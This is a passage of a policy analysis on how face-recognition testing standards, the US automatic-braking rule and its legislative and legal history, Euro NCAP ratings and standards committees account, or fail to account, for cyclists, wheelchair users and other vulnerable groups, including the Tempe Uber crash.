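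In the international standard, ISO/IEC similarly name cleft lip and Apert's syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the shape of the skull and face, as possible causes of differences in performance. But they say the document doesn't explicitly discuss these conditions, or disabilities in general.

Adding these people to the existing tables might still miss much of the problem, because a face check has several stages. The software has to find a face in the picture, judge whether the picture is good enough, decide whether a live person is in front of the camera, and only then compare the face with a stored one. Suppose that, for people with facial differences, the first two stages together reject 10% of users, the live-person check rejects 5% of those left and the comparison rejects 2% of the rest. The share locked out is

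1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 16%

A test of the comparison alone would report 2%. NIST's 2019 study used photographs that government agencies had already collected and didn't report how often people fail to get an acceptable picture taken.

Despite what it omits, the standard is useful here because it includes calculations for differences in how often a system fails to capture or enrol someone, and in how long a transaction takes. An organisation for people with facial differences could recruit volunteers with a range of conditions, pair each with someone of similar age, sex and skin tone, and have both try the same commercial face checks on the same phones. Recording the stage at which each attempt failed would show the company what to repair. Matching the volunteers would also let the organisation answer the objection that the user had held the phone badly.

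A permanent change is also possible, because ISO/IEC list the standard as due for revision. A proposal could ask them to move facial differences from the list of things the standard doesn't discuss to the groups it gives instructions for, and to require reporting of failures at every stage.

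## Changing the US rules on automatic braking

NIST can publish the gap between two groups, but a company with a poor result can keep selling its software. NHTSA has more power, because carmakers may not sell new vehicles that fail its safety standards. From 2023, cyclists, disability organisations and hundreds of private individuals tried to make the US braking tests cover more people, first by writing to NHTSA and then by going to Congress. Carmakers meanwhile pressed for an easier rule and more time to comply.

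### A thousand comments

For most rules, a US agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment on it, and then issues a final rule that responds to the main comments. People who object to the rule can petition the agency to reconsider it or ask a federal court to overturn it.

NHTSA published its braking proposal in June 2023. The proposed tests used a car ahead, or a pedestrian who crossed the road, walked along it or stood still in it, but no cyclists. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), Ken McLeod of the League of American Bicyclists welcomed the proposal because it would save lives, but said that for cyclists it was "another example of not actually being included in vehicle safety testing".

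Individuals sent about 970 of the thousand or more comments. Most supported the proposal's goals, and NHTSA said a "significant portion" added that children, people with dark skin and people who use wheelchairs or other mobility devices were particularly vulnerable. The League, Paralyzed Veterans of America, the United Spinal Association and the American Foundation for the Blind were among the organisations that asked for more kinds of test. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes for the government, and Humanetics, which makes crash-test dummies, also asked for more.

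### Which comments changed the rule

The final rule of May 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, kept the proposed pedestrian tests almost unchanged. It defines automatic emergency braking as a system that detects "vehicles, objects, and road users". This definition covers cyclists, but a car that never brakes for a cyclist can still pass every test. NHTSA said the performance requirements would focus on pedestrians until it had the research to support a wider proposal.

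The missing research on cyclists included work on a reliable test target. NHTSA's reply about disabled pedestrians and older people who walk slowly was that it knew too little to set well-reasoned requirements for every way people move.

A cyclist crossing the road poses a different problem from a pedestrian. By NHTSA's figures, a car at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) needs about 20 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would hit someone. In that time a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.7 m, and a cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers 5 m. If the car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, the pedestrian is just stepping into the lane when braking has to begin. The cyclist is still more than 3 m outside it and might be about to stop, so a car that brakes for every such cyclist will often brake unnecessarily.

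This argument doesn't apply to a cyclist riding ahead of the car in the same direction. The car only has to slow to the cyclist's speed. At the same rates, that takes a gap of about 11 m, compared with 17 m for a person walking along the road, which the rule already tests. If NHTSA had solved the problems with its cyclist target, it could have started with this case.

The rule allows mannequins with skin colours from very light to very dark. ISO's standard for pedestrian targets doesn't specify skin colour, so NHTSA used the specification for cyclist targets. Several organisations wrote in support of the range, but it was already in the 2023 proposal, so their comments can't have been the reason for including it.

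Other comments did change the rule. Porsche and Volkswagen pointed out that the proposed test with a child running out gave no distance between the mannequin and the farther of the two parked cars, so NHTSA added one. Bosch, a parts supplier, recommended a newer way of measuring the mannequins' radar echoes, and NHTSA adopted it after its own testing showed it was more accurate. Manufacturers asked for a delay of up to eight years. NHTSA agreed that they needed longer to meet the night-time requirements and allowed five years instead of the proposed four.

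An outside measurement also helped to save a requirement. Several carmakers objected to the tests in the dark, especially those with lower-beam headlights. NHTSA kept the tests, citing in its published explanation the number of pedestrians who die at night and an IIHS finding that several systems that did well in daylight did badly in the dark. That citation is good evidence that the finding influenced the decision.

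Porsche's request was much easier to grant than a new mannequin would have been, so the comparison is a little unfair to the campaigners. Even so, Porsche gave NHTSA a correction, Bosch a method and IIHS a test result, all of which the agency could use immediately, while the comments about skin tone included no data.

### The Magnus White bills

In July 2023, a few weeks after NHTSA published its proposal, a driver killed Magnus White, a 17-year-old racing cyclist, near Boulder, Colorado. His parents founded The White Line, a road-safety organisation, and took the matter to Congress, which can order NHTSA to write a test.

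Their first bill, in 2024, lapsed when that Congress ended. Representative Joe Neguse of Colorado sponsored the next one. According to PolicyRisk's *Magnus White Cyclist Safety Act of 2025*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, this second bill would have required braking systems to detect people across the full range of skin tones, clothing and protective gear.

In February 2026, Neguse and Yvette Clarke of New York introduced a third version, H.R. 7353, which changed "Cyclist Safety" in the title to "Safe Streets for Everyone" and broadened the text to match. U.S. Congress' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026) lists "individuals traveling in wheelchairs", along with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, among the vulnerable road users a car would have to detect. Cars would have to respond to all of them regardless of the colour of their skin, clothing or gear.

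That same month, the bill passed its first markup, a session in which committee members amend a bill and vote on it. Avid Cyclist's *The Magnus White and Safe Streets For Everyone Act Passes* (2026) still described the bill's aim as detecting people regardless of clothing colour or skin tone.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee then folded the proposal into a much larger bill, H.R. 7389, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which it approved by 48 votes to 1 on 21 May 2026. Members considered a complete replacement text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026). One section still had the title "Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act", but its contents were very different from the earlier proposal.

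| | H.R. 7353, February 2026 | H.R. 7389, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People the car must detect | Cyclists, motorcyclists and all other vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and wheelchair users | Cyclists and motorcyclists |
| Their appearance | The entire range of colours of skin, clothing and protective gear | Targets with high and low reflectance |
| Light | Daylight and low light | Daylight and dark |
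| Car's speed | The full range in the existing rule for pedestrians | A range that takes account of real crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists |
| Pedestrians | Same protection as cyclists | The Secretary of Transportation must "consider" whether the rulemaking record can also improve their safety |
| Deadline for the existing braking rule | September 2029, fixed by law | Not mentioned |
| Longest time from enactment to compliance | About four and a half years | Six years |

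The May bill dropped the February bill's wording on skin and wheelchairs. It also dropped the sentence that would have stopped NHTSA from postponing the existing rule, which the agency proposed to do six months later. If enacted on 1 January 2027, the February bill would have required carmakers to comply by mid-2031, and the May bill by the start of 2033.

Supporters described the result in conflicting ways. After the vote, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote that cars would have to detect bicyclists and motorcyclists, which agrees with the May text. The day before the vote, in a statement published by Endurance Sportswire (2026), The White Line thanked the committee's leaders and listed wheelchair users among the people covered. The February bill included a test for wheelchair users, but the replacement dropped it.

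### Why the words may have gone

Neither text gives reasons for the change. One possible reason is that US safety standards must use objective terms. A laboratory can measure reflectance, the share of light that a surface sends back, but nobody can test "the entire range" of colours. The new wording also has an advantage for cyclists, because it would cover reflective clothing. Reflective strips prevented two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's track test from braking at all.

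But the wording doesn't guarantee a test with darker skin. NHTSA could comply by putting a light jacket and then a dark one on the same pale mannequin. The need for objectivity also doesn't explain why skin was removed, since NHTSA already uses a measured range of skin colours.

For wheelchair users, the more likely obstacle was the lack of a standard test target, which Congress could have ordered NHTSA to develop. The wheelchair section of H.R. 7389 instead covers automated systems for securing wheelchairs inside a vehicle. United Spinal sent a letter supporting the bill. House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) lists the letter among the documents for the May session under the name "SecureRide", which probably refers to that section. A disability organisation can reasonably support a bill that helps its members as passengers, even if it doesn't cover them as pedestrians.

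Disabled people may have lost a second opportunity in the same negotiations. The February version of the larger bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would have created an 18-member committee to advise on NHTSA's car ratings and recommend technologies to include in them. One seat was for a disability organisation, two were for crash victims' families or groups that speak for victims, and four were for carmakers. The May text's table of contents lists no section on this committee.

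### From committee to law

Congress renews its funding for roads and public transport every few years in a surface transportation bill, and members often attach other measures to it. ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026), a guide from a transport-technology association, lists the $580 billion House version, H.R. 8870, and H.R. 7389 as separate bills. Another committee had agreed to the funding bill on 22 May. The White Line's statement incorrectly described H.R. 7353 as already part of that bill.

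The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June that vehicle standards fall under the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had passed H.R. 7389 as its part of the wider package. Including a small measure in a funding bill can help it become law, but can also delay it. Consumer Reports urged Congress to pass the safety measures separately if funding disputes stalled the rest.

Committee approval doesn't bind NHTSA. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it, and the May version would then give NHTSA three years to write the cyclist rule. As of December 2026, the braking standard still has no cyclist test.

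### The carmakers' case

Carmakers said they supported automatic braking but objected to how strictly NHTSA proposed to test it. Their main objection was to the no-contact requirement, under which a car fails if it touches the mannequin at all. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade group, argued that this was impracticable and would encourage systems that brake when they shouldn't or take control away from the driver. Some companies preferred a mixed standard that would require no contact at lower speeds and a large enough reduction in speed at higher ones.

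NHTSA answered with tests of six cars from the 2023 model year. The table shows how many met the night-time requirements.

| Pedestrian at night | Upper beams | Lower beams |
|---|---|---|
| Walking into the road from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing still | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walking along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The lower-beam results matter more in practice. In an IIHS study of 3,200 vehicles with no other traffic close by, only 18% had their upper beams on.

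Honda objected that the tests went beyond what its cameras could do. NHTSA replied that it didn't have to limit a standard to one company's choice of sensors, and concluded that the tests were "ambitious, yet achievable". NHTSA's reading of "practicable" is reasonable for a rule with five years' notice, because one successful car shows that the task is possible. But other carmakers may still be unable to do it across their whole range, at an acceptable price and without more false alarms.

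The Toyota Corolla, one of the six cars tested, illustrates the case for a mixed standard. With the car's lower beams on and the pedestrian mannequin walking along its path, the Corolla avoided the mannequin in two of five runs and hit it at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. It fails under the rule, as would a car that never brakes. But a standard that permits slow impacts gives carmakers less reason to eliminate them, and even a slow impact can badly injure a frail person or tip over a wheelchair.

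False alarms are a legitimate worry too. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and drivers who stop trusting the system may switch it off where they can. NHTSA describes the rule's two false-alarm tests as only a baseline, so groups asking for more test targets would strengthen their case by also proposing more false-alarm tests.

### The lawsuit and the delay

The Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. In November, NHTSA granted part of their request but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

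On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the rule. Three days later a new administration took office and told agencies to reconsider recent regulations. In February the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, asked the court to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the rule. The Alliance didn't oppose the request, and the court granted it within four days. In a March 2026 status report, the department told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. According to Harris and colleagues, the case was still on hold in April 2026, so the judges had not ruled on any of the carmakers' arguments.

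NHTSA announced the proposal on 24 November 2026. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply, and small ones until September 2032. That would give large carmakers more than seven years from the final rule, close to the eight that manufacturers requested in 2023. The proposal also clarifies how far a car's speed may vary during a test and sets out how to check that a braking system detects its own faults.

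In 2024 NHTSA wrote that braking systems were "evolving rapidly" and had improved significantly within a year or two, but in 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The evidence in the announcement is the preliminary round of tests, in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates to compare with those of the six 2023 cars.

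These results support a delay less strongly than they seem to. Carmakers designed the 2025 models years before the original deadline, when they had no duty to pass, so a failure in 2025 doesn't prove that they would have failed in 2029. The best argument for the delay is that a company that needs new cameras or radar has to choose them several years before a model goes on sale. Carmakers told NHTSA in 2023 that changing hardware outside the normal design cycle would be costly.

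NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to more than 700 additional deaths. The figure would be lower if carmakers introduced better systems before the new deadline. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the decision "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially confusing because the department was also speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

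It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. The department announced its plan in a report to the court, which connects the two, but the reason NHTSA gave was slow technical progress, and the new administration was reviewing regulations anyway. The carmakers did gain time, because the case stayed open without a ruling while the agency prepared to give them part of what they wanted.

### Where each group stands

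The levels of uptake below apply to the US braking standard in December 2026.

| Group | Test in the standard | Covered by the May 2026 bill | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Yes, in daylight | Only as pedestrians whose safety the Secretary must consider | 4 once carmakers have to comply |
| Cyclists | No | Yes | 2, barely |
| People with darker skin | No separate test, but the mannequin may have dark skin | No guarantee of a test | Below 1 |
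| Wheelchair users | No | Only if the Secretary counts them as pedestrians | Below 1 |

The tests cover children better than any other affected group, but that coverage was already in NHTSA's original proposal. Some commenters wanted the child mannequin used in every test, and NHTSA didn't adopt this. The test in which a child runs out from behind parked cars takes place only in daylight, because NHTSA reasoned that this very rarely happens at night.

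Cyclists reach level 2 (measured once) because NHTSA has tested cars with cyclist targets and discussed the results publicly, although the trials mainly revealed problems with the targets. They are also the only one of the four groups for whom Congress might order a new test. The White family's campaign influenced the bill, as the bill's title shows, but it has not yet changed any test.

Darker skin falls short of level 1 because that level requires the owner of the test to accept that a failure exists. NHTSA agreed only that sensors should detect every skin tone, and the published studies of pedestrian detectors don't establish whether cars on sale fail to do so. Similarly, NHTSA has accepted that its set of mannequins is incomplete, but not that cars fail to brake for wheelchair users. The entry for darker skin still looks harsh, because a carmaker can't know which mannequin NHTSA will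 choose and so has some reason to prepare for a dark one.

Both groups can now supply the missing evidence. NHTSA is accepting comments on the delay for 60 days after formal publication, so until late January 2027 at the earliest, and it has asked for performance data. Its questions are about practicability and unwanted braking, and track results for a darker-skinned mannequin or a wheelchair target would be relevant to both. If a car already on sale stops reliably for these targets at night, that is evidence that the existing deadline is practicable. Results showing that the car hits them would give NHTSA the data it said in 2024 that nobody had provided.

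## Working through car ratings and standards committees

The US braking standard still has no cyclist test, but Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has been testing cars with a dummy cyclist since 2018. Euro NCAP awards cars up to five stars, which carmakers want for their advertising, though it can't keep a car off the market.

### How a star rating changes a car

Euro NCAP publishes its tests well before it uses them, so carmakers have time to choose the cameras and radar for a new model with the next tests in mind. Its *Test Protocol* (March 2017) detailed the pedestrian and cyclist tests that would count the following year. Its *Rating Review 2023* (2023) laid out the scheme for 2026 to 2028 and discussed plans for 2029. BikeBiz's *Dutch cyclist detection test introduced by Euro NCAP for new cars* explains that the tests are only advisory, but that carmakers tend to adopt them because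 a good result helps to sell cars.

Euro NCAP began testing whether cars brake automatically for other cars in 2014 and added pedestrians in 2016. It added cyclists, and pedestrians in the dark, in 2018, according to the European Transport Safety Council's news item *Latest Euro NCAP five-star rating scheme includes cyclist-detection Autonomous Emergency Braking*. The Nissan Leaf was the first car to take both the cyclist and night-time pedestrian tests. Euro NCAP's *AEB Cyclist* dates the test with a cyclist emerging from behind parked vehicles to 2020, and the test with a car turning across an oncoming cyclist's path to 2023. Euro NCAP also added motorcyclists in 2023, with seven scenarios based on the most common serious crashes, according to its *AEB / Lane Support Motorcyclist*.

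Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored each car out of 100 in four separate areas, one of which is crash avoidance. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, explain that a car needs a minimum score in every area to earn a given number of stars. Frontal collisions provide 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points, as the points table in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* shows. Adding up the tests in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) gives this division:

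| Who or what the car must avoid | Points |
|---|---|
| Other cars | 24 |
| Motorcyclists | 16 |
| Cyclists | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 10 |

A car that didn't respond to any cyclist could lose those 10 points and make them up elsewhere. Pedestrians have somewhat better protection, because a car can't score any points for frontal collisions unless its system responds to a walking adult from 10 km/h, by day and by night. Euro NCAP has no such condition for cyclists.

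### A cyclist in the lane ahead

In one of the cyclist tests, which NHTSA could have started with, a car comes up behind someone riding in the same direction. The dummy rides at 15 km/h, the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h, and nobody touches the brake. Laboratories vary the bicycle's position across the front of the car, from near one edge to well past the middle.

Another test covers the warning to the driver at car speeds of 50 to 80 km/h, with the cyclist dummy also moving, at 20 km/h. The warning must come at least 1.7 seconds before the collision. At 80 km/h, the car approaches the cyclist at a relative speed of 60 km/h, so it must warn the driver while the cyclist is still about 28 m ahead.

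A car can earn some of the points in the braking test even if it hits the cyclist. The table shows what would happen at 60 km/h if the car braked at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Car starts braking this long before the collision | Speed of impact, relative to the cyclist | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | No impact | 100% |
| 0.6 seconds | 17 km/h | 50% |
| 0.5 seconds | 24 km/h | 25% |
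| 0.3 seconds | 34 km/h | None |

Unlike the US no-contact rule, Euro NCAP's scale gives the maker of a mediocre system a reason to improve it by a tenth of a second. But it also lets a car earn points even if it hits a cyclist at 24 km/h.

Testing every combination of speed and position would take too long, so the carmaker predicts how its car will do in each one. Euro NCAP then chooses a few at random for a laboratory to check, usually three from the ordinary range of each scenario and two from a more difficult range. If the carmaker has offered only its own assurance as evidence, it loses a third of the ordinary range's points for one failure in the three runs and all of the points for two failures.

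If a car can avoid the cyclist in 80% of the combinations and hits the cyclist too fast to earn points in the rest, a carmaker that reports this accurately gets 80% of the points. A carmaker that claims 100% for the same car would pass all three checks about 51% of the time and fail exactly one about 38% of the time, for an average score of about 77%. Exaggerating therefore lowers the score on average, although a lucky carmaker could get full marks. Unlike NHTSA, Euro NCAP also lets a carmaker pay for two more runs after a failure, and the car must pass both.

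### Clothing, skin and wheelchairs

Euro NCAP's 2026 track tests still use a standard adult pedestrian, child, cyclist and motorcyclist. The frontal-collision protocol doesn't include a wheelchair user or mention skin colour.

Euro NCAP does reward cars for coping with variation. Palao and colleagues write that carmakers can tune a system to do well in a narrow set of tests without making it equally reliable elsewhere. IIHS and AAA had given a similar warning in the US. About 10% of the points for frontal collisions now depend on "robustness layers", Euro NCAP's term for changes to the basic test. Laboratories check some of these on the track, including small changes in the dummy's speed, starting point and direction.

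Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists other things that laboratories can add to a test, such as bins, bollards, parked bicycles, a second pedestrian and glare from another car's headlights. None of the frontal tests on the list changes the dummy's clothing or adds a wheelchair.

Clothing comes under a layer called "appearance", which covers differences in colour, accessories and shape. Another layer, "type", covers different kinds of road user; the example for cyclists is a person on a standing scooter. A carmaker could use either layer to show that its car recognises wheelchair users, but it doesn't have to. For both layers, the carmaker sends Euro NCAP evidence from real driving, and laboratories don't check them on the track.

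Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires the carmaker to supply, as evidence for each layer and kind of road user, at least three video clips of three to five seconds in which the system classifies the road user correctly. A system that recognised people in dark dresses only one time in ten could still meet this requirement, because the carmaker would need only about 30 encounters to collect three clips.

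The template also has spaces for detection rates, but not for a separate rate for any group of pedestrians. Carmakers may leave out figures that they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP aims only to judge whether each company has made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to check its system, not to compare companies' figures.

Road evidence has an advantage over a track test because it shows real people instead of dummies and can cover far more of them. Euro NCAP could make this evidence much more informative by asking carmakers to report every encounter with a wheelchair user over a fixed period, including those where the system failed, so that they couldn't submit only the successes.

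Appearance earns very few points. In the tests where a child steps out from behind parked cars, for example, it is one of ten layers that equally share 0.25 points for robustness, so it is worth 0.025. Across all the frontal tests with pedestrians, it is worth about 0.11 of the 100 crash-avoidance points. The figure for cyclists is the same.

However, Euro NCAP has tried different clothes on the track. Palao and colleagues describe research with four cars in which the adult dummy ran into the road in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress. They conclude that some changes in what a car's sensors perceive were critical for certain cars, but that changes to the dummy's speed, direction or starting point caused problems more often. They chose variations for the ratings based on whether each one mattered in real crashes, challenged current systems and was practical to repeat. Reflective clothing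 is therefore at level 2 (measured once) in Europe as well as in the US.

Euro NCAP's next major update is due in 2029, and the 2026 version took three years to prepare, so groups that want a change should approach the organisation now. They could propose dressing the dummy differently in one of the three checks that laboratories already run for each scenario. This would be inexpensive because it adds no runs, but someone would have to specify the clothes precisely enough for every laboratory to use the same ones.

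### From a Dutch project to a European law

Cyclists took more than a decade to get from a research project to a requirement for every ordinary new car.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | TNO, a Dutch research organisation, starts a project to develop a cyclist test |
| June 2016 | The project ends |
| March 2017 | Euro NCAP publishes its test |
| 2018 | The first car takes the test |
| 2019 | The EU adopts its General Safety Regulation |
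| 2020 | ISO publishes a standard for the cyclist dummy |
| July 2026 | New cars and vans in the EU must be able to brake for cyclists |

The last step took effect on 7 July 2026. All new cars and vans must now have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service-Public, the French government's information site, says owners don't have to modify cars already on the road. Models produced in numbers below 1,500 a year need only the older kind of system, which brakes for other cars.

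EU law requires cars to pass tests of braking for cyclists (level 4). The ratings only measure it routinely (level 3), and a car can fail the cyclist tests and still do well overall. But Palao and colleagues describe regulation as focused on minimum performance, while Euro NCAP's ratings test a much wider range of situations.

NHTSA is waiting for a standard wheelchair mannequin, but a rating programme can start wheelchair tests with a well-researched target and let the formal standard follow. Euro NCAP was testing cars with a dummy cyclist two years before ISO published the standard for one.

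### Who got cyclists into the tests

TNO ran the Cyclist-AEB Testing System (CATS) project with carmakers and their suppliers to design both the dummy and the test (TNO, 2018). BASt, a German research institute, and 4activeSystems, an Austrian maker of test equipment, supported the project.

The test designers chose the situations from crash databases. TNO (2015) said in a presentation that the aim was to base the tests on the most relevant crashes between cars and cyclists in EU countries. Crash data can explain why Euro NCAP tests cars with a cyclist crossing the road, but not why those tests began in 2018, because cyclists had been dying in such crashes for decades.

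*Development of a Cyclist-AEB Testing System* (van Montfort, 2016) reports that the project's partners presented their test to the Euro NCAP working group on vulnerable road users, and that Euro NCAP's plans for 2018 and 2020 followed their findings on both the scenarios and the dummy. Van Montfort worked for TNO and had an interest in claiming this influence, but the claim is specific and the dates fit.

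CATS gave Euro NCAP a cyclist test that was ready to use, but it probably didn't persuade Euro NCAP to start testing cyclists. The 2015 presentation gave a finishing date of early 2016 "to be in time for Euro NCAP time line", so Euro NCAP must already have planned to test them.

Robbert Verweij, a Euro NCAP board member and an adviser at the Dutch Ministry of Transport, told BikeBiz that the wish to save cyclists' lives had inspired the Dutch government to fund a major project, which produced the test. He also credited "the joint efforts of governments and cyclists' associations". Such a statement from a decision-maker can support a claim about cause, but Verweij was praising his own ministry and didn't say what the associations had done.

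The Dutch interest in cyclists went back further. *SaveCAP Project Summary* (van Schijndel-de Nooij, 2013) presents an earlier TNO project that identified automatic braking and airbags on the outside of the windscreen as ways to protect cyclists and pedestrians.

Carmakers had their own reasons to take part in CATS. Some were selling cars that could detect cyclists before Euro NCAP tested for this, and a rating would let them advertise it. Taking part also gave carmakers a say in how difficult the test would be. The test can still be a good one, but a group that joins such a project should expect carmakers to argue for situations their cars can already handle.

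The European Cyclists' Federation, which represents cycling organisations, welcomed a European Parliament committee's vote for automatic braking and other measures in the General Safety Regulation, according to Cycling Industry News' *ECF takes further steps towards cycling safety with vehicle safety measures*. The article does not show whether the federation influenced the law. The CATS research may have contributed more directly, since TNO's summary of it was also a document for the United Nations group working on international braking rules.

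Dutch public money and a consortium of researchers and carmakers most likely made the cyclist test possible by 2018. Cyclists' associations may well have persuaded the government to pay for it, but Verweij's remark is too general to show that.

### The motorcyclists' own test

In October 2016, the Federation of European Motorcyclists' Associations (FEMA) and two Dutch riders' groups, KNMV and MAG NL, told RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, that they were worried about partly automated cars. According to Westerband (2018), RDW responded by proposing its own tests of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The tests were meant to show whether these systems detected motorcycles less well than cars.

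RDW found that the systems could detect motorcycles but responded badly when one rode near the edge of its lane. The British Motorcyclists Federation reports that in many of the tests the car's driver had to step in to prevent a collision. ACEM's *How will automated cars impact motorcycle safety?* (2019), a position paper from the European motorcycle makers' association, also calls the results "unsatisfactory" and confirms that the riders' groups had requested the test. It explains that motorcycles are hard for these systems to handle because they vary in shape, move differently from cars and are small enough to be easily hidden.

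This was efficient campaigning because the riders didn't have to buy cars or hire a track. The result also came from a public authority that carmakers couldn't easily accuse of bias. RDW became an ally too, and the British Motorcyclists Federation says that RDW and FEMA have since lobbied, in Europe and internationally, for test standards to include motorcyclists.

Euro NCAP added its motorcyclist tests in 2023, but the link to this campaign is uncertain. The tests drew on MUSE, another research project with industry partners, which analysed crashes and then built a soft motorcycle and rider that a car could hit safely. Damon, in a paper on the project, says that Euro NCAP quickly became interested because motorcyclist protection was already on its roadmap. This explains the 2023 tests more directly than the Dutch tests do, which involved cruise control rather than emergency braking.

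The 2026 tests cover a situation close to the one the riders had complained about. In tests where a car approaches a motorcycle from behind, Euro NCAP places the motorcycle at several positions across the car's path, including near either edge. This could reflect the lobbying or ordinary test design, since Euro NCAP varies the position of cars and bicycles in the same way.

Wheelchair users could follow the same two steps. A national vehicle authority could test a few cars with a prototype wheelchair target, which would give campaigners a result to quote. A consortium like CATS or MUSE could then develop the target and the test for Euro NCAP. Palao and colleagues say the working group behind the 2026 tests consists of laboratories, carmakers and technical experts, so a disability organisation would probably need a partner with access to it. Verweij's position shows that a national government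 can be such a partner.

### The slower American ratings

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives cars star ratings for crash protection and rollover resistance. It separately tells buyers which recommended crash-avoidance technologies a car has. In late 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian braking, but not cyclist braking, to the recommended technologies from the 2026 model year. In 2025 it postponed the change to the 2027 model year.

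An American cyclist therefore has neither a legal test nor a government rating to rely on. Many carmakers sell related models in Europe and the United States, so some American cars may already have software developed for Euro NCAP. Buyers can't assume this, because a carmaker can fit different sensors or settings in each market.

A rating has less force than a law, but it can be a better place to introduce a new case, because a rating programme can include a test that most cars fail. The best argument for adding cyclists to the American ratings first is that NHTSA could use the results to judge how practicable a legal test would be.

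### Who sits on a standards committee

Ratings and laws rely on ISO's standards for test targets. Each country's national standards body casts one vote in ISO. The experts who write the text come mainly from companies, laboratories, universities and government agencies. ISO doesn't pay them, so their employers generally cover their time and travel. A carmaker can afford to send an engineer to meetings for several years, but a small disability organisation usually can't.

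A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions don't count. If 20 participating countries vote on a draft that includes a wheelchair target, the draft passes at 15 to 5 but fails at 14 to 6, because 30% of the votes are against it.

A small group of experts makes most of the decisions while writing the draft, before the final vote. A disability organisation can have more effect by getting one knowledgeable person into that group through the national standards body than by campaigning before the vote. That person should bring measurements, such as the seat heights and radar echoes of real wheelchairs, because the other members will need numbers to put in the text.

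The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the organisations that write American safety standards, normally limits any one interest group, such as manufacturers, to a third of the voting members on a safety standards committee. This keeps carmakers from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't guarantee disabled people a seat.

### The Tempe crash and UL 4600

Driverless cars pose a further problem because their developers choose most of the test cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel.

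The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 m away, travelling at about 70 km/h, and could have stopped in less than 30 m. But the software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's developers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

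This was a design failure that a suite of tests could have exposed. People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, so the situation is hardly an edge case. People pushing bicycles are less common, and they fall between two standard test targets. Euro NCAP has a pedestrian dummy and a cyclist dummy, but a car could recognise both and still misclassify someone pushing a bicycle. It could also misclassify someone pushing another person's wheelchair.

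The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off while the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the simulations suggest that ordinary braking technology could have prevented the death.

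Two years after the Tempe crash, the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published the standard UL 4600, though the dates alone don't show that the crash led to it. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the 281-page document as the industry's first standard devoted to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles. Its primary author was Koopman, the engineer who told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that he wants developers to choose edge cases by risk.

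A developer that follows UL 4600 writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard isn't a list of tests. UL says it prescribes topics that the argument must address. Its scope includes risks from what pedestrians and other road users do, according to the text reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards.

For wheelchair users, part of a safety case might look like this:

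| Part of the argument | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle gives way to wheelchair users as reliably as to people on foot |
| Reasoning | It has met a wide enough range of chairs and ways of moving, by day and by night |
| Evidence | 600 staged crossings with 60 volunteers at a safe distance, and track runs with a wheelchair target |
| Known gap | Few volunteers travelled backwards, so the developer will collect more data before driving near a rehabilitation hospital |

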